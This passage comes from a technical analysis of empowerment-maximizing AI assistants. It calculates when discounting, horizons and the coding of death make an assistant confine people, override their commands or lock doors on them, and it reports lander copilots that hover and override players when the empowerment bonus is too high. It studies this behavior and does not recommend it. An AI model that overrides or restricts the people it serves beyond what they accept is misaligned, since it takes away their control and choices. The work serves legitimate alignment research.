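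With this coding, a longer look-ahead weakens the incentive to protect people. In the yardstick case, the robot halves a person's options to prevent a risk of death only if that risk is above 1 percent at γ_r = 0.9, or above 11 percent at γ_r = 0.99. At γ_r = 0.999, it would not do so even to prevent certain death. If death is instead coded as a lasting state, the threshold is 0.1 percent at all three settings.

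Heitzig and Potham do not propose coding a person's death this way. They describe harm to a person as later disempowerment, which fits a lasting state better. In their example of a robot with a destroy button, the destroyed state loops back to itself, so the person continues to lack the robot's help. For this reason, the robot usually disables the button. Their general framework, however, assumes a finite world without loops, so a designer would have to represent a lasting death by repeating the dead state until the model's last step.

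A robot's list of people can create the same problem. Heitzig and Potham calculate the group's power using a fixed set of people. If a designer instead removed people from the set when they died, their negative contributions would disappear and the group's measured power would rise.

One solution is to add a constant of 1, so that each step scores 1 − 2^(−ηP). A person with zero bits of power then scores zero, and anyone with more scores above zero. Death has the same effect on the total whether it ends the sum or continues forever as a state with zero bits, and the robot still gives up half the options at a risk of about 0.1 percent. This reward has the same form as the walkers' reward of 1 minus effort. A plain sum of bits needs no constant, because zero bits already add nothing.

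Zero must also be the lowest score a living person can get, or the robot may rate some lives as worse than death. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, power can be negative. A person whose situation is left entirely to chance among four outcomes has −2 bits. With η = ξ = 1, the penalty for this is 4 per step, compared with 1 for a lasting death at zero bits, so the robot would rate that life as worse than death. The 2026 version prevents this for a single person by requiring every state to belong to some goal.

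Some training environments restart after a death. If the code treats the restart as the next step of the same life, death barely lowers the empowerment objective, because the person soon has ten bits again. Restarts also matter for the proof by Myers and colleagues linking empowerment to a person's rewards, which assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. They note that a world that resets to any possible state satisfies this assumption automatically. Permanent death violates it, because a dead person can reach no other state.

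### Checks on each choice

A designer can look for an added constant by disconnecting the person's controls in a simulation. The person's true empowerment is then zero, so any other value the estimator returns is error, and the designer can subtract it if it is the same across several such states. The estimator should also return zero for a dead person. The designer can also add one bit to every step that the code counts and solve for the best policy again. If the policy changes, the assistant's behavior affects how many steps the code counts, and the designer needs to find out which endings are responsible.

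For the scale, the designer can calculate the risk at which the assistant would halve a person's options, and repeat this for people with different numbers of outcomes. On the plain scale, the threshold falls from 10 percent at 10 bits to 5 percent at 20 bits. On the curved scale with η = ξ = 1, it falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. The designer can then ask the people the assistant will serve whether they would accept such a restriction for so small a risk. Repeating the calculation with a more detailed description of the same world shows how much the threshold depends on the description.

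The designer can test the end state by having the assistant choose between two options: the person dies at once, or they live on with the least power the model allows a living person. The designer should run this test at every discount the assistant might use, because a coding that passes at γ_r = 0.99 can fail at 0.9999. If the assistant chooses death at any setting, the designer should correct the end state or the zero point before adjusting the horizon. The training code should also record whether each episode ended in death, success or a time limit, so the designer can check what the assistant counts after each kind of ending.

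## What a shorter horizon curbs, what it costs and what could replace it

A designer who finds an assistant too protective can shorten its horizon, either by measuring the person's influence over fewer steps or by lowering γ. This removes only some of the restrictions, and it gives less weight, or none, to harms and opportunities further ahead. Designers can also change the weight of survival in other ways, such as adding a separate survival constraint. The figures in the examples are again illustrative. Unless stated otherwise, a person has 1,024 possible outcomes, or 10 bits, and the assistant sums bits over time, discounted by γ, and counts zero after death.

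### Which restrictions disappear

Lowering γ from 0.9999 to 0.99 stops the assistant from locking the workshop to keep out the fumes. It also stops the assistant from confining someone completely for 100 steps to avert a 5 percent risk of death. The assistant will still take away options permanently to prevent an imminent death, because γ cancels in that comparison.

A low γ does make the assistant less willing to restrain someone briefly when danger is imminent. Holding a person still for one step reduces the total by a share 1 − γ, so the assistant does it only if the risk of death is larger than that. At γ = 0.9, it would not hold someone for one step to prevent a 5 percent risk of death. But it would permanently cut their outcomes from 1,024 to about 724 to remove the same risk.

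Lowering γ can therefore replace a short restriction with a permanent one. Suppose the assistant can prevent an otherwise certain death either by holding the person for 10 steps or by permanently halving the number of outcomes they can reach. Halving reduces the total by 10 percent at any γ. Holding reduces it by 9.6 percent at γ = 0.99 and by 18 percent at γ = 0.98, so a small reduction in γ makes the assistant choose the permanent restriction.

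A short measurement horizon has a similar effect. On the open grid described earlier, a person who can't move for one step can reach 41 cells instead of 61 within a five-step horizon, which lowers their empowerment by almost 10 percent. With a 100-step horizon, the loss is 0.2 percent. An assistant with the five-step horizon would pull someone out of danger only if the risk of death were above 10 percent.

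### Harms that arrive too late to count

An assistant can close a collapsing bridge at the last moment, but other dangers require action long before the harm. Suppose a solvent doubles what a person can do in the workshop, from 512 outcomes to 1,024, but kills everyone who uses it D steps after they first touch it. Only withholding the solvent from the start prevents the death. The assistant compares

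10 × (1 − γᴰ) / (1 − γ) with 9 / (1 − γ)

and hands over the solvent if γᴰ is below 0.1. At γ = 0.9, it does so if the death comes at least 22 steps later. At γ = 0.99 the delay must be at least 230 steps, and at γ = 0.999 at least 2,302. An assistant that considers only the person's n-step empowerment hands it over whenever D is greater than n.

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to weigh a dangerous tool's benefits against later injury only if γ_r is above 0. At γ_r = 0, the robot scores only the state in which the person is holding the tool and is unhurt. That score includes the person's capability to attain later goals, so it partly accounts for later injury, but an injury that comes after the person would have reached those goals does not affect it.

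They also expect the robot's aversion to unequal power to make it even less willing to give someone the means to harm others. That reluctance depends on the robot counting the victims' later loss, so a low γ_r weakens it too. Their curved scale offsets some of this effect. With one person and the settings used earlier (η = ξ = 1), a robot with γ_r = 0.99 hands over the solvent only if it takes more than about 690 steps to kill, compared with 230 on the plain scale.

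### Openings out of range

Salge, Glackin and Polani begin their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. They think most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because people value being prepared. But a corkscrew adds almost nothing to three-step empowerment unless a bottle is within three steps. At a horizon of one step, even a tiny room scores the same as an open field.

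In the divided grids of Ji and colleagues, described earlier, a door could matter little at γ = 0.5 but a great deal at γ = 0.95. Their measure samples a future state, and the chance that this state is at least five steps ahead is γ⁵, which is 3 percent at γ = 0.5 and 77 percent at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.5, the other half of the grid therefore adds very little to the measure for someone five steps from the door.

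In another of their grids, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top lets it into areas it otherwise can't enter. Under the policy that maximizes potential empowerment, the agent fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the world. If γ were low enough, the agent would have no reason to fetch the key.

An assistant can pass up such investments on a person's behalf. Suppose it can stay and provide help that adds one bit at every step, or leave for 100 steps to fetch a ramp that will add four bits at every step after it returns. It fetches the ramp only if γ is above about 0.986. At γ = 0.9, it would go only if the trip took 13 steps or fewer. An assistant with a low γ leaves the workshop unlocked, but it also has little reason to spend time repairing the source of the fumes.

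### The argument for a long horizon

Jacob Cannell argued for long horizons in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Cannell starts from the claim that almost everyone would like more wealth, health and power, whatever they intend to do with them. The essay models a person's values as a discounted sum over time. As the discount factor approaches 1, the best plans for very different values begin the same way, by gathering resources and options. An assistant that maximizes long-run empowerment would therefore serve the long-term part of almost anyone's values without having to learn what those values are.

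This argument supports a high weight on survival, since a dead person can't pursue any long-term plan, but it does not cover short-term values. Cannell accepts that someone who buys an expensive meal to eat alone gives up future options for present pleasure, and suggests that the assistant learn such preferences directly from people.

Readers of the essay replied that people want to use their options as well as keep them. A tourist on a deep submarine trip and a protester who has volunteered to be tied to a tree have both chosen to have less influence for a while. Myers and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method, noting that a family that has a child has far fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Another reader of the essay worried that the assistant might instead change people so that they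 want power for its own sake.

The sharpest disagreement was about death. One reader asked what the assistant would do if a person decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell answered that an assistant maximizing only that person's empowerment would never prefer that they die, and saw this as an advantage. In Cannell's view, people who want to die are suffering, and nearly all of them would choose to end the suffering without dying if they could. The critics objected that a person should not have to overpower or bargain with an assistant to get something they might validly want. An empowerment objective can't settle this because it contains no information about what the person wants, so it doesn't distinguish a passing crisis from a settled wish.

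The readers also disagreed about the horizon. One pointed out that a short cutoff makes the assistant shortsighted, while a long one gives it a reason never to let people spend their money. Cannell suggested matching the assistant's discount to the person's own, but warned that going too far in this direction makes empowerment diverge from the person's long-term goals.

The earlier thresholds for confinement show how much it matters when an assistant's discount factor differs from the person's. A person who discounts their future options at 0.99 per step would accept 100 steps of total confinement only to avoid a risk of death above 63 percent. An assistant with γ = 0.9999 would impose it for a risk of 1 percent. Cannell notes that people have limited horizons partly because they die, and expects their discounting to weaken if they live much longer. For people with ordinary lifespans, the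 argument for a discount factor close to 1 is weaker.

### A proof that needs a reversible world

Myers and colleagues give a mathematical version of the case for long horizons. They prove that, under certain assumptions and for γ sufficiently close to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is their effective empowerment objective, and J is the average reward the person obtains across many possible goals, scaled to be at most 1. β measures how strongly the person favors actions that lead to more reward, and e is about 2.718. If the inequality holds, a person with high empowerment can't have a very low average reward. They do not say how close to 1 the discount has to be.

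The proof has two main steps. First, as γ approaches 1, the sampled future state lies so far ahead that no single action still affects it. The action then gives information about that state only because both depend on what the person wants, so influence over the far future can't exceed the information that actions give about the person's reward. Second, Myers and colleagues show that a person whose actions give much information about their reward must also be obtaining a good deal of that reward.

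The stated assumption for the first step is that, for some behavior of the person and the assistant, every state is reachable from the starting state. A world with permanent death can satisfy this, because a living person can reach both the living states and death. But the proof also requires the far future to be the same whatever state the person is in now, and this fails if some people are permanently dead while others are still alive.

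The inequality fails in a small example. A person chooses once between an action that leads to a safe room, where they stay forever, and one that kills them. With β = 0.1, they barely respond to reward and choose each action about half the time. Both end states are reachable from the start, so the stated assumption holds. As γ approaches 1, the choice fully determines the sampled future, so E approaches one bit, or 0.69 in the formula's natural units, and its square root approaches 0.83. The right side is at most 0.1/e, or about 0.04. Any irreversible choice causes the same problem.

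If death is unavoidable, the proof fails for a different reason. Everyone's far future is the same, so the first step holds, but nobody can influence that future. With a hazard of 0.001 per step and equal influence at every delay, total empowerment is about 2,500 bits at γ = 0.999, 830 at 0.9999 and 98 at 0.99999, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. In that limit, the inequality guarantees only that the person's reward is not negative. Designers therefore can't use this theorem to justify a γ close to 1 for an assistant whose users can die.

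Ji and colleagues prove a newer bound that does not require γ to be close to 1 or every state to remain reachable. It concerns an agent that has learned a set of skills and then finds out what the reward is. If the world has a finite number of states, choosing the best skill gives an average reward of at least

I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the information that the choice of skill carries about the future state. That is roughly 0.35 units of reward per bit.

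This bound's weakness is its assumption about what people want. In its simplest form, it assumes that each state's reward is an independent random number with an average of zero and the same spread. Death would then be as likely to have a positive reward as a negative one. Ji and colleagues show that if rewards depend more on some states than on others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit to the agent is close to zero. Real preferences about death are surely uneven in this way.

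Their result also does not rank states. In one example, an agent at one starting point can reach either of two end states with near certainty. From another, it can aim for any of three but often lands in the wrong one. The first starting point has more empowerment, but the second gives more reward on average once the agent knows its goal. An assistant that chose a person's starting point to maximize their empowerment would pick the first.

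### Mixing several horizons

A designer who wants neither a short horizon nor a long one can combine them. Schneider and colleagues calculate empowerment at every horizon up to the length of an episode and add up the results with weights that shrink by a factor λ:

E_λ = E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

They developed this to prepare agents for later tasks, and they say it avoids having to choose a horizon to suit each environment. No agent in their gridworld could die.

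The mixture does preserve differences between places that a long horizon hides. With a five-step horizon in the 10-by-10 maze, the assistant gave up the best-connected cell for the worst-connected one once the risk reached 37 percent. With a 100-step horizon, it did so at practically zero risk. If the assistant gives the two horizons equal weight, the threshold is 17 percent.

Even with mixing, the designer still has to decide how much survival should count, by choosing λ. An assistant that maximized this score at a single state would trade a constant 1,024 outcomes under a lasting hazard of 0.001 for as few as 956 safe outcomes at λ = 0.9, 545 at λ = 0.99 and 32 at λ = 0.999. The same values of γ in an ordinary discounted sum give almost the same figures. If the assistant also adds up the scores over time with a discount γ, survival counts twice, as it does in the objective of Myers and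 colleagues.

### Measuring only the living, or adjusting the exponent

A more direct way to reduce the weight of survival is to measure empowerment only over futures in which the person is alive. This removes the factor S from the erasure formula S log₂ N. A person with 1,024 outcomes then scores 10 bits whether their risk of death is zero or 99 percent. An assistant that maximized only this score would move a person from complete safety to near-certain death if that added one more outcome.

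A score averaged only among survivors could even rise when people die. Suppose someone is equally likely to end up in a place with 2 outcomes (1 bit) or a place with 1,024 (10 bits), for an average of 5.5 bits. If everyone in the first place dies, the average among survivors is 10 bits. An assistant would then have a reason to leave dangers in the places where people have the fewest options.

The measure is more useful inside a sum that still counts zero after death. Survival then affects the objective only through the sum. For the lasting hazard at γ = 0.99, an assistant using the double discount would give up 17 percent of the bits. This change would reduce that share to 9 percent.

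A designer can also keep S and raise it to a power k, so that the score is Sᵏ log₂ N. Setting k = 1 gives channel capacity, k = 0 ignores death, and larger values make the assistant more protective. Milosevic and colleagues use a parameter λ that works this way, although they do not describe it as an exponent. They set the chance of continuing after each step to exp(−λc), where c is the size of any violation of a limit, so doubling λ squares the chance of surviving any given sequence of events.

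The exponent k lets a designer have the assistant look far ahead for opportunities without making it equally protective. With a hazard of 0.001 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, k = 0.1 gives the same survival factor as a 100-step horizon without the exponent. The assistant would then need at least 529 safe outcomes to give up 1,024 risky ones, rather than 13, and would still count opportunities hundreds of steps away.

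Setting k = 0.1 also weakens protection against imminent death. To remove an immediate 10 percent risk of death, the assistant would accept no fewer than 952 outcomes, compared with 512 at k = 1. A shorter horizon would have left the minimum at 512.

It is also hard to find one exponent that suits every risk. If a designer wants the assistant to halve a person's options when the risk is 1 percent, k must be about 10.5. With the same k, the assistant would accept leaving the person with about 10 of 1,024 outcomes when the risk is 10 percent. The k needed in the first case also depends on how many outcomes the person has, so describing the world in more detail changes it.

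### A survival constraint

A designer can set a minimum probability of survival instead of valuing survival in bits. Milosevic and colleagues maximize a survival-weighted reward while requiring that the probability of surviving to a random time, drawn with the discount γ, be at least ρ. If an assistant used the person's empowerment as the reward, people could understand and debate ρ without knowing about bits. Adding light switches to the description of the world would not change ρ.

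The hazard that the constraint permits still depends on the horizon. With ρ = 0.9, it permits a lasting hazard of up to about 0.0011 per step at γ = 0.99, but only 0.00011 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, fumes with a hazard of 0.001 meet the constraint, so the assistant weighs options against risk as usual and leaves the workshop open. If the hazard is 0.0012, the chance of survival is 89.3 percent, below the required 90 percent. An assistant that can only lock the workshop for good or leave it open must then lock it, even if that leaves the person no choices.

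Because ρ applies to the average, an assistant that may choose at random can satisfy the constraint by locking the workshop in about 7 percent of cases. Milosevic and colleagues state that their constraint concerns survival averaged over a random horizon, and that their method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions. An average of 90 percent could mean that one person in ten dies immediately and the rest face no danger.

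People who are already very ill present a harder problem. Suppose an incurable illness has a hazard of 0.002 per step. At γ = 0.99, the person's chance of surviving to the random time is at most 83 percent, however well the assistant protects them, so the assistant can't satisfy a constraint that requires 90 percent. Training methods for such constraints usually keep raising a multiplier, η, until the constraint is met. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a fixed η has the same effect as adding η to the reward at every step.

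For an assistant, η is therefore a constant number of bits per step of life, like the constants in the earlier table. If training kept raising η, the assistant would eventually impose almost any restriction on the sick person for a slight increase in survival. The designer could prevent this by capping η or by setting ρ relative to the best survival each person can achieve.

Heitzig and Potham mention a related possibility: letting the robot pursue some other goal, provided long-term human power never falls below its starting value. They warn that this condition may be impossible to meet, because a person's prospects can decline through age or accident whatever the robot does, and people sometimes give up options deliberately.

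### Softer maximization

The last alternative is to make the assistant pursue its objective less strictly. Heitzig and Potham give their robot a parameter, β_r, for how strongly it favors the action with the best score. At a low β_r, it often chooses actions that score slightly worse. Heitzig and Potham allow this to guard against actions that only appear to empower people, either because the robot's model of the world is wrong or because the measure leaves out part of what power means.

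Softening limits the damage from such errors but does not change the risk at which the robot prefers to restrict someone. On their curved scale, a softer robot still has a threshold of about 1.5 percent for locking the workshop. It locks the door half the time at that risk, and this rate changes more gradually as the risk rises or falls.

At β_r = 1, the robot locks the workshop in about 6 percent of cases when there is no danger. When leaving the door open carries a 50 percent risk of death, the robot still leaves it open in about 3 percent of cases, so over 23 independent decisions of this kind it is more likely than not to do so at least once. Raising β_r to 5 makes both errors very rare, but the robot then also follows a mistaken estimate of the danger almost always.

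## What assistance experiments show about the size of the effect

The assistance experiments described here show how much an assistant's behavior depends on its estimator, its discount and the weight of its empowerment term. None of them measured the risk of death at which an assistant starts to restrict a person, and the closest event to a death in any of them is a crash in a video game. A direct test of that threshold could reuse much of their design.

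*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gave players of a spacecraft game a copilot whose reward contained no empowerment term. Du and colleagues added an empowerment term in 2020. Myers and colleagues moved to harder gridworlds and a cooking game in 2024. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how an assistant affects people it is not serving.

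| Experiment | Could the person die? | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander game, Reddy and colleagues | No, but the lander could crash | Type of pilot, presence of a copilot, tolerance for poor commands | Landings, crashes, reward |
| Lander game, Du and colleagues | No, but the lander could crash | Weight of the empowerment bonus | Landings, survey answers |
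| Gridworld with blocks, Du and colleagues | No | Method of assistance, set of possible goals | Success, steps to the goal |
| Gridworld with blocks, Myers and colleagues | No | Method, number of blocks, planning discount of 0 or 0.9 | Reward |
| Cooking game, Myers and colleagues | No | Method, kitchen layout | Reward |
| Gridworld with a bystander, Yang and colleagues | No death described | Assistant's objective and abilities | Empowerment of the user and the bystander |

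### A protective copilot without an empowerment bonus

In the Lunar Lander game, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The copilot receives the player's commands but can't see the flags. In the version by Reddy and colleagues, the reward penalizes speed and tilt throughout the flight, and at the end adds a large reward for landing at the site or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

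The copilot can replace the player's command with its own. It scores the available actions, giving the worst one zero, and a parameter α sets how far below the best score a command may fall before the copilot replaces it. At α = 0, the copilot always takes the action it rates highest, and at α = 1, the player's command always stands. In the study with people, α was 0.6 while they were pressing keys, so any command that scored at least 40 percent as high as the best action went through. When only two actions are available, such as opening or closing a door, the copilot replaces the lower-rated one at any α below 1, because that action always scores zero.

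In tests with simulated pilots, most of the crashes the copilot prevented did not become successful landings. Flying alone, a pilot with slow reactions landed at the site in 15 percent of episodes and crashed in 75 percent. With the copilot, it landed in 29 percent and crashed in 19 percent. The share of flights that ended in neither a successful landing nor a crash rose from 10 to 53 percent. For a pilot that sometimes chose the wrong action, that share rose from 15 to 60 percent. These flights may have run out of time or come to rest in the wrong place.

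Twelve people also flew the lander, and all of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The human-copilot teams landed more often than the copilot flying alone, but they also crashed more often. Participants found the copilot too aggressive in stabilizing the lander, which slowed its descent. A copilot can therefore restrict people for the sake of safety even if its reward doesn't include their empowerment.

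### Adding a bonus for empowerment

Du and colleagues started from this design and added their variance proxy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the copilot's reward. They trained copilots for 500 episodes with simulated pilots, tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10, and got the best results at 0.001.

The bonus helped some simulated pilots much more than others. For the pilot that sometimes chose the wrong action, the landing rate rose from 8.5 percent with an ordinary copilot to 30.7 percent with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot that steered sideways toward the site but never fired the main engine, it rose from 2.8 to 10.8 percent. For the slow pilot, it was about 38 percent with the ordinary copilot and 37 percent with the empowerment copilot.

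Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17 percent of episodes without the bonus and 33 percent with it, a statistically significant difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 3.6 without the bonus and 4.7 with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot with the empowerment bonus gave them more stability but less control over the side thrusters.

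We can't infer the weight of survival from these landing rates. The study with people does not report how many failed flights were crashes and how many were flights the copilot prolonged. The coefficient was also chosen by its results in the game, which favors copilots that land, so any setting that made the copilot too protective to land would have been rejected before the study began.

Du and colleagues found that as they raised the coefficient, the copilot generally concentrated more on stabilizing the lander. When the coefficient was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper had asked whether the proxy rewards the copilot for preventing a landing. Near the site, many random trajectories end in the same place, so the variance falls as the lander approaches its goal. Another reviewer warned that an overly aggressive copilot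 might change how people behave, which would make it hard to tell the copilot's caution from the player's.

### When hovering scores more than landing

The coefficient and the discount jointly determine whether the copilot hovers. Suppose a hovering lander earns a bonus of b at every step, after multiplication by the coefficient. Landing earns a single reward L and ends the game. If the lander is about to touch down and the game has no time limit, the copilot scores more by hovering when

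b / (1 − γ) > L

Dividing the coefficient by ten therefore has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9. Du and colleagues tried coefficients spanning a factor of one million, which corresponds to changing 1 − γ by the same factor. Their paper does not give the discount or the length of the proxy's rollouts, so readers cannot use it to convert the best coefficient into a horizon or a weight of survival.

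The equivalence is only partial. The next table gives the smallest bonus per step at which the copilot hovers, with a landing reward of 100. In the last column, the lander is 100 steps from the ground and would earn no bonus on the way down.

| Discount γ | About to land, no time limit | About to land, 1,000 steps left | 100 steps from landing, 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.0003 |
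| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A time limit caps how much a copilot can gain by hovering. With 1,000 steps left, it can collect at most 1,000 bonuses, so a bonus below 0.1 never outweighs the landing reward, even when γ is very close to 1. Without the limit, the bonus needed to outweigh the landing reward keeps falling as γ approaches 1.

Height matters even more when γ is low. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives in 100 steps is worth less than 0.003 now, so almost any bonus is enough to keep the lander in the air. In the last column, the bonus needed to cause hovering is largest when γ is close to 0.99. Lowering γ to 0.9 to stop hovering near the ground could therefore make it worse higher up, whereas lowering the coefficient would reduce it at every height.

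If the lander earned the same bonus while descending as while hovering, the delay would not matter in a game without a time limit. The copilot would collect the bonus during the descent either way, and when the lander reached the ground, the choice would be the one in the first column.

Hovering is only indirect evidence about survival. A safe landing ends the game and stops the bonus just as a crash does, so the bonus itself gives the copilot no reason to prefer landing to crashing. In the workshop example, by contrast, the person keeps their options unless they die.

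The crash penalty also favors hovering. Suppose the penalty is as large as the reward for landing. If 40 percent of landing attempts end in a crash, an attempt is worth on average only a fifth of the landing reward, so the copilot hovers for a fifth of the bonus it would need if every attempt succeeded. If half of the attempts end in a crash, any positive bonus is enough. An observer who sees only that the lander hovers can't tell how much of the effect comes from this penalty.

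An experimenter could separate the causes by letting the player drive the vehicle around after landing, so that only a crash would end the player's influence. If driving gave the player 10 bits of empowerment and hovering gave 8, and the copilot had no other rewards, it should attempt a landing whenever the risk of crashing was below 20 percent, whatever the discount. A copilot that stayed in the air at lower risks would be either giving survival more weight than the objective implies or overestimating the risk.

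### Experiments without danger

In the gridworld built by Du and colleagues, movable blocks trap a simulated person who wants to reach a goal the assistant can't see. When blocks surrounded the person in the center of the grid, an assistant that tried to infer the goal, treating every cell as a possible goal, succeeded in 50 percent of trials. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in every trial but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 2.3 in the other assistant's successful trials. With the variance proxy for empowerment, the average was 6.7 steps.

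In this experiment, empowerment led the assistant to free a confined person. The gridworld gave the assistant no reason to leave the person confined, so the result is evidence that the assistant values options, but it doesn't measure how many options the assistant would give up to prevent a death.

Myers and colleagues found that results depended heavily on how empowerment was estimated. With two blocks, their contrastive method and the earlier method of Du and colleagues reached similar rewards. With more blocks, the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a cramped kitchen layout of the cooking game, the contrastive method earned 91.3 points, the random assistant 69.3, and the earlier method 5.1. The simulated people could not die, but such large differences suggest that a threshold for restricting people measured with one method would not apply to another.

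The assistant that Myers and colleagues trained with a planning discount of 0 did far worse than the one with 0.9. Freeing a trapped person may take several moves, and an assistant that plans only for the current step gets no credit for a move that just sets up the next one. This result is evidence that short planning makes an assistant less effective, but not that it leaves people freer, because the assistant had no danger to overreact to.

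Adding a small hazard to their gridworld would not have revealed much about the effect of the planning discount. If the measurement discount was also 0.9 and each action has equal influence at every delay, the assistant would give up 1.8 percent of its bits to avoid a lasting hazard of 0.1 percent per step, as calculated earlier. Setting the planning discount to 0 lowers that share to 0.9 percent, and few layouts would offer a choice close enough to show the difference. With a hazard of 5 percent per step, the share would fall from 52 to 31 percent, and an assistant choosing between two rooms could easily behave differently under the two settings.

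Yang and colleagues added a bystander, a second simulated person who shares the space but whom the assistant does not serve. The assistant maximizes the user's effective empowerment, summed over time with a discount. They say the assistant has disempowered the bystander if the bystander's total is lower than it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts they generated, depending on the assistant and the setting.

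Changing the assistant's objective led to very different rates of disempowerment in the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for these losses to exceed any gains elsewhere.

The assistant's objective gives the bystander's survival no weight of its own. If the simulated world included deaths, the assistant would protect the bystander only when the bystander's death would reduce the user's options. It would also lock a door to protect the user without counting the options that a bystander in the same room would lose.

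Comparison with a reference assistant could also show how much an assistant restricts its own user, but the user's total empowerment would not distinguish confinement from death. Suppose a person has 10 bits of empowerment at each of 1,000 steps under the reference assistant, summed without a discount. Total confinement for the last 500 steps reduces the sum by 5,000 bits, and so does death halfway through. An experimenter would have to record deaths and restrictions separately.

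Other studies have changed whose options count. According to Du and colleagues, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) gave a game companion an objective that combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own, and the companion's influence on the player. This objective weighs the player's survival against the companion's. If each had 10 bits of empowerment and both counted equally, sacrificing the companion to prevent a less than certain death of the player would lower the sum of those two terms. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), according to Yang and colleagues, had an assistant maximize the number of choices available to another agent, which requires knowing that agent's states but not its actions.

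Researchers have since begun to study empowerment-maximizing assistants for writing code. A programmer's survival is not at stake in this work, so these studies can test whether the objective makes an assistant useful, but not how strongly it would lead the assistant to protect someone.

### A direct test of the calculated thresholds

A small gridworld would be enough to test the effect. Suppose walls separate a 4-by-4 room from the rest of an 8-by-8 grid, with a single door beside the grid's outer edge. A simulated person starts in the room and can move one cell or stand still at each step. At the beginning, the assistant either closes the door permanently, which leaves 16 cells reachable, or leaves it open, which makes all 64 reachable. The open door lets in a hazard that can kill the person in any cell, including those in the room.

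The person can get from any cell to any other in 18 steps or fewer. At a horizon of 20 steps or more, the closed room is therefore worth 4 bits and the open grid 6 bits multiplied by the chance of survival. Death is a lasting state worth zero. If the assistant sums the person's n-step empowerment over time with a planning discount of γ, it should close the door when

(1 − q)ⁿ × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γq) < 2/3

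The first factor is the chance that the person survives the measurement horizon, and the second is the effect of deaths on the sum. The table gives the hazard per step at which the assistant should start to close the door.

| Horizon n | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.39% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 0.40% | 0.37% | 0.21% | 0.044% |
| 500 | 0.081% | 0.080% | 0.068% | 0.029% |

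An experiment that varies only one setting could miss most of that setting's effect. For example, varying γ only at a long horizon could make it seem unimportant. At a horizon of 20 steps, lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.9 raises the threshold by a factor of 29. At 500 steps, the same change raises it by a factor of less than 3, because the measurement still includes steps far in the future.

Horizons shorter than 18 steps need a separate calculation because the number of reachable cells then depends on where the person stands. In five steps, a person beside the door can reach 29 cells if it is open and 15 if it is closed. With γ = 0, the assistant should close the door once the hazard reaches about 4.3 percent per step.

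The experimenter should also replace the lasting hazard with a one-off danger that strikes immediately. The calculated threshold is then 33 percent for every γ and every horizon of at least 20 steps. If the measured threshold changes with γ, the assistant is counting something other than the person's bits and a value of zero for death. For example, an error of 2 bits per step in a sum that stops at death would lower the threshold to 25 percent.

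The one-off danger also makes estimators easy to tell apart. The next table uses γ = 0 and assumes that random actions spread the person's end positions evenly. The last column adds six light switches that the person can operate from any cell, with a horizon long enough for the person to use them.

| Estimator | Risk at which the door closes | With six light switches |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 33% | 17% |
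| Goal attainment, exponent 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of positions, if the dead remain beside the door | 88% | 88% |
| Count of end states in 1,000 samples | 98% | 31% |

As in the workshop, the switches add detail to the world description without changing the danger. The threshold for the counting estimator should change most, because the estimator's samples cover almost all of the 64 cells but not all of the 4,096 combinations of cells and switch positions. Real random walks tend to stay near the starting point, so the experimenter should recalculate the variance and counting figures from simulated walks before comparing them with an assistant's choices.

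In another version, the hazard exists only outside the small room. As with the machine behind the workshop door, an assistant that maximizes channel capacity with γ = 0 should leave the door open at any level of risk, but one that assumes random actions may close it. With a higher γ, the result also depends on how often the simulated person goes out, so the experimenter should test the same assistant with both a cautious and a careless person.

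The experimenter can measure protective pressure as well as the weight of survival by letting the assistant repair the source of the hazard in a fixed number of steps and reopen the door at any time. If the assistant can make the repair while the door is closed, keeping the person in permanently is never the best plan, because the person could have 16 safe cells during the repair and 64 afterwards. An assistant that kept the door closed after a successful repair would be restricting the person for some reason other than the calculated weight of survival.

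For each setting, the experimenter should compare the formula with an exact solution of the gridworld and then with a trained assistant. A gap between the formula and the exact solution would point to a mistake in the assumptions or the code, while one between the exact solution and the trained assistant would come from the estimator or learning. The experimenter should raise the risk in small steps, repeat each run with different random seeds, and record the risk at which the assistant closes the door half the time, along with deaths, steps spent behind a closed door, and how often the person reaches randomly chosen goals.

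Episode length needs care. With γ = 0.999 and a horizon of 20 steps, resetting the world every 1,000 steps would raise the threshold from 0.049 to about 0.10 percent, because a death would remove less of the future. At a hazard of 0.049 percent, a person dies about once in 2,000 steps, so a learned estimator would need about 200,000 steps of experience outside the closed room for its data to include 100 deaths.

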